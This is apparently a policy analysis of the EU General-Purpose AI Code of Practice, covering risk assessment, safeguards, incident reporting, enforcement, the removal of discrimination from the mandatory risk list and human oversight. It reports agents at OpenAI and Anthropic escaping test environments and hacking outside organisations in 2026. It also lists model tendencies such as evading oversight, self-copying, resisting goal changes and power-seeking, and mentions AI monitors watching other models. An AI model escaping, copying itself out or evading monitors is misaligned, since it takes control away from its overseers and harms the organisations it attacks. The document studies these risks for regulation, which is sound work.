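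Providers must then use the test results to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Suppose 200 criminal groups try to attack hospitals each year and 1% succeed without the model, which makes two successful attacks. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, there will be six. At €50 million per successful attack, the four additional attacks add €200 million a year in expected harm.

Real estimates will rarely be this neat, because nobody knows how many groups are trying. The Code also accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate", or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". Such ratings may be more honest than an invented percentage, but they are harder for an outsider to check.

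### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4, the core of the procedure, requires the laboratory to define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. These tiers are levels of danger based on what a model can do. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the laboratory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

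Blockport reports that a model reaches OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyber offence if it could find and build working "zero-day exploits", attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. METR's sample tier is easier to measure. A model reaches it if it succeeds half of the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR stresses that its tiers are not prescribed by the Code and that its sample protections may not be sufficient.

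A company may still be able to release a model that reaches a high tier if good safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for errors. Suppose it uses METR's eight-hour tier and its tests show that the model can complete six-hour tasks. If earlier tests captured only two-thirds of a model's real ability, this model's true limit could be nine hours, and the provider should treat it as having reached the tier.

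Finally, the risks must be acceptable in total as well as individually. If each of four independent risks had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2%.

### Reducing the risk or stopping

If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must not develop, release or use the model until it has fixed the problem. It may have to delay the release, restrict who can use the model or withdraw one already on the market. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as a cycle that continues until the risks are acceptable.

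For cyber offence, the laboratory could train the model to refuse requests for attack programs, filter the model's answers or give only vetted security researchers access to its strongest hacking abilities. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them. In METR's template, the company checks the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities. Before it develops a model in the sample tier, it must secure the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by most malicious attackers.

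The Code itself sets an unusually specific minimum for security. A laboratory must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for insiders, including both employees and AI models, and keep models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

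### Outside evaluators and two exceptions

The provider must test the model for each systemic risk and, with two exceptions, must also have it tested by qualified evaluators who do not depend on the provider financially or otherwise.

To count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the laboratory must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship that is much better at hacking would not. The choice of reference model is the weak point, because a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the laboratory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

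The other exception applies when the laboratory cannot find qualified evaluators. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a leading model for dangerous hacking skills, so an exception like this was probably necessary. But the laboratory runs the search itself and might find nobody if it offers unattractive terms.

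Outside testing continues after release. The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

### Reporting to the AI Office

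A provider must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. In the report, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The report must also include the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. In the samples from a cyber offence evaluation, for example, officials could read what the model did when a tester asked it to break into a server.

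The laboratory does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. If it is acting in good faith, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its main justification. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

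If the model contributes to serious harm, the deadline for an initial report depends on what happened.

| Type of incident | Days to report after learning of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

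A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. The company must submit its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code also covers "near misses", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If someone stopped an agent's escape in time, the laboratory might not have to file an incident report, but it could have to update its Model Report and review its framework.

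### How the procedure differs from a checklist

ALTAI includes a question on whether the developer red-teamed its system, and "yes" is a complete answer. Under the Code, the provider must use red-teaming results to estimate how much harm the model could do, and then justify accepting any remaining risk. Two providers with identical safeguards can reach different conclusions about that risk if one model is much better at hacking.

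Many of the properties on the HLEG's list also appear in an appendix to the Code as possible sources of risk, including discriminatory bias, unreliability, poor explainability and the level of human oversight. A provider considers how these properties affect risk, for instance whether weak oversight makes a large cyberattack more likely, but does not pass or fail on any of them.

The laboratory also has to start testing earlier than a software firm, which checks its hiring tool for conformity when the product is nearly finished, before selling it. The laboratory runs quick tests while its model is still in development, at points it sets in advance. In METR's template, one of these points comes each time the effective training compute doubles. Early testing makes sense for cyber offence because a model can be stolen, or can attack someone from inside the laboratory, before it is released.

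A checklist has the advantage of being the same for every company. If two firms both say they let recruiters overrule a hiring tool, an inspector can check both claims in the same way. Under the Code, each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so there is no common answer to the central question of whether a model's risk is acceptable.

### Should companies set their own limits?

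Suppose two laboratories each estimate a 1% chance per year that their model will contribute to a disastrous cyberattack. The first accepts a risk of up to 2%, and the second only up to 0.5%. Only the first can release its model, even though both models pose the same danger to potential victims. A company under pressure from competitors has a reason to choose the higher limit.

The Code does restrict this choice. A company must set its limits in advance, so it cannot wait for the test results and then declare them acceptable. It must also justify the limits to the AI Office and record how and why it changes them. But the Code does not forbid a company from raising a limit if it can offer a justification.

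Companies' limits can be compared at least in part, because several companies have published theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares Measure 4.1 with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A regulator could use such comparisons to challenge the company with the loosest limit.

The drafters never fully explained why they let companies set their own limits on acceptable risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but give no details. The Code's recitals come closer to explaining the decision. They describe the search for the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and say that the Code should encourage companies to improve on existing methods. A fixed limit written in 2025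 might have been out of date within a year. The drafters also had little guidance from Article 55, which does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

Companies like this flexibility. In explaining why it would sign the Code, Anthropic supported public visibility into safety practices "while preserving private sector agility". It also said the frameworks the Code requires would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

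The need for flexibility is a convincing reason to let laboratories choose their test methods, which change quickly, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much harm society should tolerate. Better hacking benchmarks do not make a city blackout more acceptable. The Commission could leave the tests to the laboratories and still publish a maximum tolerable risk, as regulators do for some dangerous technologies. Until it does, much depends on whether officials are willing and able to reject poor justifications.

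### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, for which the safety chapter may not matter. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies worldwide would have models with systemic risk.

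Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed, and must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories.

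Companies that refused to sign the Code are still subject to Article 55 and have to persuade the AI Office that their own methods are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta's refusal suggests that companies could resist the pressure.

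### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, test their models and fine them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure. Officials can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on. They can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with that provider or any other in the previous 12 months.

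In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to people's health. This power is important because the Code lets a company release a model without waiting for approval. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

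Using these powers requires people who understand the models. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that, some months before the powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, so that the AI Office could compete for experts with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

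The first big test came from incidents in summer 2026, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on a Euronews report, says that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

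Stanciuc notes that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. According to Bloomberg, the Commission is preparing formal investigations. It had not yet opened them by early December.

### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

Some lawyers conclude that the Act's research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. On this view, the Act does not apply to a laboratory's experiments until the laboratory puts a model on the market, and other laws, such as those against hacking, deal with any damage. A practical argument for the exemption is that if every test that went wrong could lead to a fine, laboratories might run fewer dangerous tests and learn less about their models.

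The Commission has counterarguments. Under its guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the provider must assess systemic risk continuously from then on. Later versions developed from the same run count as the same model. Suppose a laboratory releases a model in March and tests a stronger version in July. If the July version escapes, the laboratory can hardly claim that the model had not yet reached the market.

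The case is harder if the escaped model came from a new training run and nobody outside the laboratory had used it. Under the guidelines, the test would still fall within the model's lifecycle, but the guidelines are not binding and cannot override an exemption in the Act. The Code is voluntary and cannot override one either, although its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage systemic risks during development.

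People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then focus more on whether the company should have foreseen the escape than on the escape itself. This reading fits the purpose of Article 55 more easily, since an agent that can break into other organisations is dangerous whether or not it is for sale.

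The Commission may also be able to avoid part of the dispute, because the Code requires a company to update its report on a model if an incident involving a similar model seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Even if the escaped agents ran on exempt research models, officials could examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic reassessed the related models they were already selling.

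## Why is large-scale discrimination not on the Code's mandatory list?

Every company that signs the Code's safety chapter has to assess four risks for each model: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first two drafts of the Code also required companies to assess large-scale discrimination, which corresponds to the fifth of the HLEG's seven requirements (diversity, non-discrimination and fairness). The drafters made this assessment optional in March 2025, then chose a position between mandatory and optional in the final text of July 2025.

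### The list in four versions

The Code's first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed six mandatory risks. One was the use of models to automate AI research, which could speed up AI development unpredictably. In December the drafters moved this under loss of control, which left five. In March 2025 they removed discrimination, the only mandatory risk they ever dropped without making it part of another.

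The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the risk most fully. It covers illegal discrimination against large numbers of people, for instance when many organisations use a model for important automated decisions, or when developers build applications on a model and its discriminatory patterns carry over. The hiring tool in the earlier example fits both cases. The draft excludes deliberate misuse and lawful free expression.

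Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reproduces the optional risks from March. In the table, "must consider" means a provider has to think about whether the risk is systemic, but has to assess it fully only if the provider decides it is.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
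| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Not a separate risk | A possible cause of loss of control |
| **Large-scale discrimination** | **Mandatory** | **Mandatory** | **Optional** | **Must consider** |
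| Harm to privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Absent, but raised as an open question | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Harm to the environment | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Harm to animals | Absent | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |

In December, the drafters explained how they had chosen the mandatory risks. They considered the Act's definition of systemic risk and the nature of the harm, such as how fast it happens and whether anyone can reverse it. They also used three practical criteria: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a provider can assess it, and whether anyone has shown how. Discrimination fits these practical criteria well, since researchers have tested language models for bias for years. The final Code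 still refers to international approaches but no longer includes the other two practical criteria.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has providers select the systemic risks that are "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Providers would therefore be the first to decide whether large-scale discrimination meets that standard.

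### How the appendices fit together

The final list of risks is in Appendix 1 of the safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues. Appendix 1.1 lists five types of risk from the Act's definition, including risks to fundamental rights, and then gives examples such as risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. Appendix 1.4 lists the four specified risks, which a provider must assess regardless of its own view of them.

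Appendix 1.2 of the Code sets the test for risks that are not on the mandatory list. It lists three essential characteristics, which repeat conditions from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and six contributing ones, which make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Large-scale discrimination in hiring has most of these characteristics, at least in part.

| Characteristic | Does large-scale discrimination in hiring have it? |
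|---|---|
| Essential: specific to high-impact capabilities | Disputed |
| Essential: significant impact on the Union market | Probably, if many qualified people cannot get suitable jobs |
| Essential: can spread along the value chain | Yes, because any tool built on the model may inherit its bias |
| Contributing: grows with capabilities | Evidence is mixed |
| Contributing: grows with reach | Yes |
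| Contributing: happens fast | Partly; one update can change thousands of tools overnight, but the harm builds up over months |
| Contributing: sets off other risks | Weakly |
| Contributing: hard to reverse | Partly; an employer can replace the tool but cannot give anyone back a lost year of work |
| Contributing: a few actors or events do disproportionate harm | Yes, because one company's model can affect millions of applicants |

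The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the first row. Hacker and colleagues read the Act to mean that a risk is specific only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

### When a provider still has to assess discrimination

The laboratory that trained the hiring tool's model cannot ignore discrimination. It has to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1 when it lists the risks that might be systemic. It then analyses each risk, including possible sources such as discriminatory bias and the number of people who use the model. If it concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must follow the same procedure as for cyber offence.

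Suppose the laboratory gives an older model and its newest one 10,000 pairs of equally good job applications. One application in each pair is in standard English and the other is in an ethnic minority's dialect. An unbiased model would choose each version about half the time. If the older model chooses standard English in 55% of pairs and the newest one in 70%, the bias has grown along with the model's capabilities, and the laboratory would struggle to deny that the risk is specific. If both models choose standard English in 70% of pairs, the laboratory could decide that the risk is not specific and assess it no further.

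The mandatory risks can also involve discrimination. The definition of harmful manipulation, one of these risks, mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics", so a provider would have to consider whether someone could use its model to target a religious minority with false claims about an election.

A provider may also have to reconsider discrimination later. When it next lists its risks, it must take into account any serious incident in which its model contributed to a breach of discrimination law. It must also take into account relevant information that the AI Office or the scientific panel sends it. The AI Office could therefore send every signatory evidence of discrimination by leading models, and they would have to consider it even without a change to the mandatory list.

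If large-scale discrimination meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess it, whether or not it is on the Code's list. In a note in the Code's second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. It suggested that the list might belong in official guidelines instead.

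### The protests of March 2025

Seven members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible. They objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CAIDP, an AI policy organisation that took part in the drafting, thought the third draft moved away from the spirit of the Act.

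The most detailed criticism is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT. CDT objected that the draft made rights risks pass two tests. A model first had to count as having systemic risk, and then its provider had to connect each optional risk to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT argued that the first test was enough, because developers build so many products on these models that even familiar risks become much larger.

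CDT also pointed out that discrimination's optional status would reduce outside scrutiny. The draft required providers to define a level of danger they would not accept for each mandatory risk, but not for discrimination. Independent evaluators only had to examine the risks a provider had selected, so nobody had to check whether the provider was right to leave one out.

Some of CDT's legal arguments are weaker. CDT notes that the Commission can replace a technical standard that does not sufficiently protect fundamental rights, and finds it "perplexing" that a code with the same fault would be acceptable. But a standard gives companies a presumption of conformity and the Code does not, so there is more reason to be strict about standards. CDT also states that the draft left out environmental risks entirely, but they were on the optional list.

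*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) is a joint letter from 16 organisations and individuals, including CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. The signatories feared providers would now choose risks from a menu instead of investigating what their models might do. They also suspected the drafters were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". They asked for fundamental rights and child protection to be included in the Code's "list of types of systemic risk".

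Appendix 1.1 of the Code's final text lists risks to fundamental rights as a type of systemic risk and gives discrimination and child sexual abuse material as examples. But critics had wanted companies to be required to assess such risks, and the mandatory list in Appendix 1.4 still has only four risks, which do not include large-scale discrimination.

### The "fundamental rights gap"

Hacker and colleagues call this omission from the Code's final version a "fundamental rights gap". They accept that the process for identifying other risks can still cover discrimination, but think this makes it uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will consider it in practice.

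They also conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act. They argue that it meets the market condition because biased hiring matches people with the wrong jobs and biased credit scoring restricts some groups' access to capital. But they concede that the evidence is mixed on whether the risk is specific to advanced models. Additional training can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and OpenAI GPT families. Implicit bias shows up in a model's associations even when its statements aren't openly prejudiced. CDT cites similar research, in which larger models processed African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers.

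To fill the gap in the evidence, Hacker and colleagues rely partly on how people use advanced models. Organisations use these models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. If an older model screens a million applications and a newer one screens ten million, the same error rate produces ten times as many wrongful rejections.

That is a good reason to worry about the newer model, but it may not satisfy the Code. The extra harm comes from the model's popularity, and Appendix 1.2 requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, while treating reach only as a contributing characteristic. Hacker and colleagues could reply that the model is popular because it is capable, but then almost any harm from a successful model would be specific to its capabilities, and the condition would exclude very little.

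### The case for a short list

The drafters' stated reason, quoted by CDT, was that the optional risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies.

This argument is reasonable for the hiring tool. The tool is high-risk, so the software firm will have to check its data for bias, and discrimination law applies to the supermarket chain. Both companies also know what the tool is for. Whether a difference in treatment is illegal often depends on the job and the employer's reasons, which the laboratory does not know. By contrast, nobody further along the value chain has a duty to test whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

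The other laws on the drafters' list add little protection against this kind of discrimination. The GDPR mainly covers personal data. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, and CDT points out that the Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of fundamental rights.

The rules for high-risk systems have gaps too. Suppose a general chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than it suggests to equally qualified men. The chatbot is not a hiring tool, so it is probably not high-risk, and no employer has made a decision that anyone could challenge. Only the laboratory is well placed to find the pattern, which it could do by asking its model the same question thousands of times and changing only the person's sex.

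CDT argues that even for high-risk systems, the software firm only has to manage risks it can reduce through its own tool's design or by providing technical information, which leaves out faults in the underlying model. This is somewhat overstated, because the firm could switch to another model or adjust the rankings, but it would need to know about the fault first. The third draft required the laboratory to document how it looked for biases in its training data, but not to share this with firms that build on the model.

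The joint letter reports and disputes other arguments made by the drafters and their supporters. One was that a narrow list would "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible", since it resembled safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to address human rights meaningfully. Copying company practice saves time, but it also leaves risks that the companies had neglected off the list.

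Industry wanted an even shorter list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the Code should cover only risks that a provider can assess in the model itself. The submission also warned against spending "finite risk management resources" on provisions with no clear benefit. It proposed making the assessment of harmful manipulation optional because manipulation depends heavily on the finished product and the Act already bans some manipulative techniques.

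The drafters kept manipulation on the mandatory list even though it depends on context and other rules partly cover it. Those two arguments are therefore less convincing as reasons to leave out discrimination. The remaining difference is whether the risk is specific to advanced models. It is easier to see how a more capable model would be more persuasive than how it would be more biased.

The worry about resources is legitimate, because few people can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and a long list could reduce the attention each risk gets. But discrimination tests need different specialists and no dangerous materials. A laboratory can change the name or dialect in thousands of CVs and compare the results automatically. Deciding which groups, languages and decisions to test is harder.

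The mixed evidence on whether capable models are more biased is, if anything, a reason to test each new one. Requiring an assessment would not imply that the model discriminates, just as requiring a cyber assessment does not imply that it can break into a hospital's computers. Large-scale discrimination should probably have stayed on the list in its narrow December form, perhaps with lighter tests than those for the other four risks.

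### Which harms come first

Companies also prioritize the four specified risks when they implement the Code. METR's template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), calls them the "primary risk categories" and leaves the company to identify others, although its definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights. OpenAI's reported definition of systemic risk, which counts only deaths and property damage, would exclude nearly all discrimination. Companies do not have to publish their full Model Reports, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company examined discrimination and rejected it as a systemic risk or barely considered it.

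The Code requires providers to assess loss of control for every model with systemic risk, but lets them decide whether discrimination needs a full assessment. The HLEG's priorities in 2019 were almost the opposite. It made fairness one of its requirements and mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote.

The second draft already required providers to identify, analyse and reduce risks, and discrimination was one of the five risks they had to include. The drafters later changed which harms were mandatory but kept essentially the same method, so the move from a checklist to risk assessment does not explain this reversal.

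Discrimination is not on the list because the Code leaves it mainly to the rules for high-risk systems, not because it was thought unimportant. When the Code was finished, those rules were due to apply to hiring tools from the same month that the Commission could begin enforcing the duties on models. The Digital Omnibus has since delayed the hiring rules by 16 months.

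## Can human oversight of a system prevent loss of control of a model?

The HLEG's first requirement, human agency and oversight, addresses a different problem from loss of control, even though a system that a person can watch and overrule seems to be under control. The HLEG's guidelines and the AI Act deal with people who oversee a particular system, such as a hiring tool, while the Code deals with whether anyone can still direct, change or switch off the model inside it.

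### Three forms of oversight

The 2019 guidelines describe three forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it once it is running. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

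In the hiring example, a recruiter in the loop would approve each ranking before anyone received a rejection. A recruiter on the loop would let the tool sort applications but watch the figures and step in if the share of rejected applicants suddenly rose. The supermarket chain's head of personnel would be in command, and might allow the tool for hiring cashiers but not store managers.

The HLEG did not treat the human in the loop as the ideal, remarking that intervention in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A spam filter that asked someone about each message would save no work, and emergency brakes that waited for approval would be useless. The guidelines add that, other things being equal, the less people can oversee a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs.

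### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
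- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The safeguards should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

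Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. So the software firm has to build the hiring tool's override and stop button, and the supermarket chain has to choose recruiters who know how to use them and are allowed to.

Article 14 does not bind the laboratory that trained the model unless the laboratory also sells a high-risk system. The laboratory's main duty towards the software firm is to provide information about the model's capabilities and limitations. Article 14 also does not cover many AI agents. A general-purpose coding agent is a system, but writing code is not a high-risk use, and neither is a hacking exercise inside a laboratory.

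### What the Code means by loss of control

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, a laboratory whose stop command works 99 times out of 100 has a control problem even if no harm has occurred yet, because the command is not fully reliable.

The definition also concerns the model rather than any one product. If the supermarket chain presses its stop button, the hiring tool halts, but the same model keeps running in thousands of other products.

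The Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, many of which are relevant to control. Some are capabilities, such as a model's ability to work autonomously, plan far ahead, recognise when it is being evaluated, evade human oversight, and copy or improve itself. Others are propensities, or tendencies, such as departing from what people intend, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI models. None of these requires a machine that matches people at everything, unlike the self-improving general intelligence that HLEG members disagreed about in 2019.

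A model that could copy itself but never tries to is less dangerous than one that does try. However, a laboratory cannot measure only a model's tendencies, because a little further training can change them. It also has to consider the model's surroundings, which under the Code include the software that others may build around it and how much computing power it will have when it runs.

### Why oversight might not be enough

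The argument that oversight cannot guarantee control has four steps:

1. A person can correct a system only if they understand its behaviour well enough to notice that something is wrong.
2. They need time to act before the harm happens.
3. The correction has to work, so the system must not resist it or get around it.
4. Advanced models can undermine all of these conditions, and a legal duty to assign an overseer does not restore them.

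Some of the conditions matter more than others for loss of control. A model that successfully resists correction fits the Code's definition almost word for word. Poor understanding or slow reactions amount to loss of control only if they persist, or if something irreversible happens in the meantime. If a recruiter misreads a ranking, for example, an applicant suffers, but the chain can still switch the tool off the next day.

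### Do people notice when the system is wrong?

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, is much older than modern AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in settings such as aviation overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they also act on its bad advice. The size of the effect depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

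In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. He concluded that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that such policies do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security and letting them blame low-level staff when a flawed algorithm fails.

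Later experiments mostly support his pessimism. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview in 1,526 scenarios, with four minutes in each to read five CVs and pick three people. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

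The participants' earlier hiring experience made no clear difference. But taking a test of unconscious associations before the task made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. Training and design can therefore help, though the gain was small compared with the AI's influence.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab found something similar among professionals in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). In its experiment, 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

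The fair AI reduced gender bias in overseers' decisions. If overseers follow good and bad advice equally, the outcome depends largely on the quality of the model. This is a good reason to impose duties on whoever can improve the model, as well as on the overseer.

In an experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often if they had a favourable view of AI, and also when a correction took extra work. A busy recruiter who has to justify each override in writing would be under the same pressure.

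These experiments are strong evidence that overseers miss subtle errors, but weaker evidence about loss of control, because every participant could have ignored the AI at any time. Someone who overlooks a slight bias in a list of candidates might still notice an agent deleting its own activity log, though the deletion might be one line among thousands that the agent produced that day.

### Can the law make overseers more alert?

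Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier could establish in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They point out that the Act makes the software firm responsible for enabling recruiters to stay aware of automation bias, while the supermarket chain controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and how accountable recruiters are for their decisions. They think the chain should share the duty and that Article 26(2) can be read that way, although it does not mention the bias.

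Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not fulfil its duty just by putting a warning on the screen, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But it is hard to prove that oversight was ineffective. One bad decision rarely shows that the overseer relied too much on the machine, and there is often no agreement on what the right decision would have been.

They illustrate this with a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its target. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter could reasonably decide that the selection was fair. A court could hardly tell whether the recruiter had exercised judgement or trusted the tool.

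Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the records for signs of inattention. If the timestamps showed that a recruiter had approved 200 rankings in ten minutes, inattention would be easier to prove. They also warn that a provider worried about liability could encourage overseers to doubt everything, and that overseers would then overrule good recommendations as well as bad ones.

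The EDPS (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agrees that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes. It often attributes this to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. Better implementation would help with the first problem, but a recruiter cannot gain control that the system's design does not provide.

### Is there time to intervene?

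In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. A car at 60 km/h travels about three metres in that time. The car that hit Herzberg had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator's attention to lapse. The operator had the authority and means to take over, so the oversight was adequate in principle.

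AI agents create the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, every five seconds. Together they take 720,000 actions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to check one action, the company would need 6,000 reviewers to check them all.

Companies therefore use AI models to monitor other AI models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as typical practice. The monitoring model reviews the other model's actions and reasoning text, and can stop that model or pass a suspicious case to a person.

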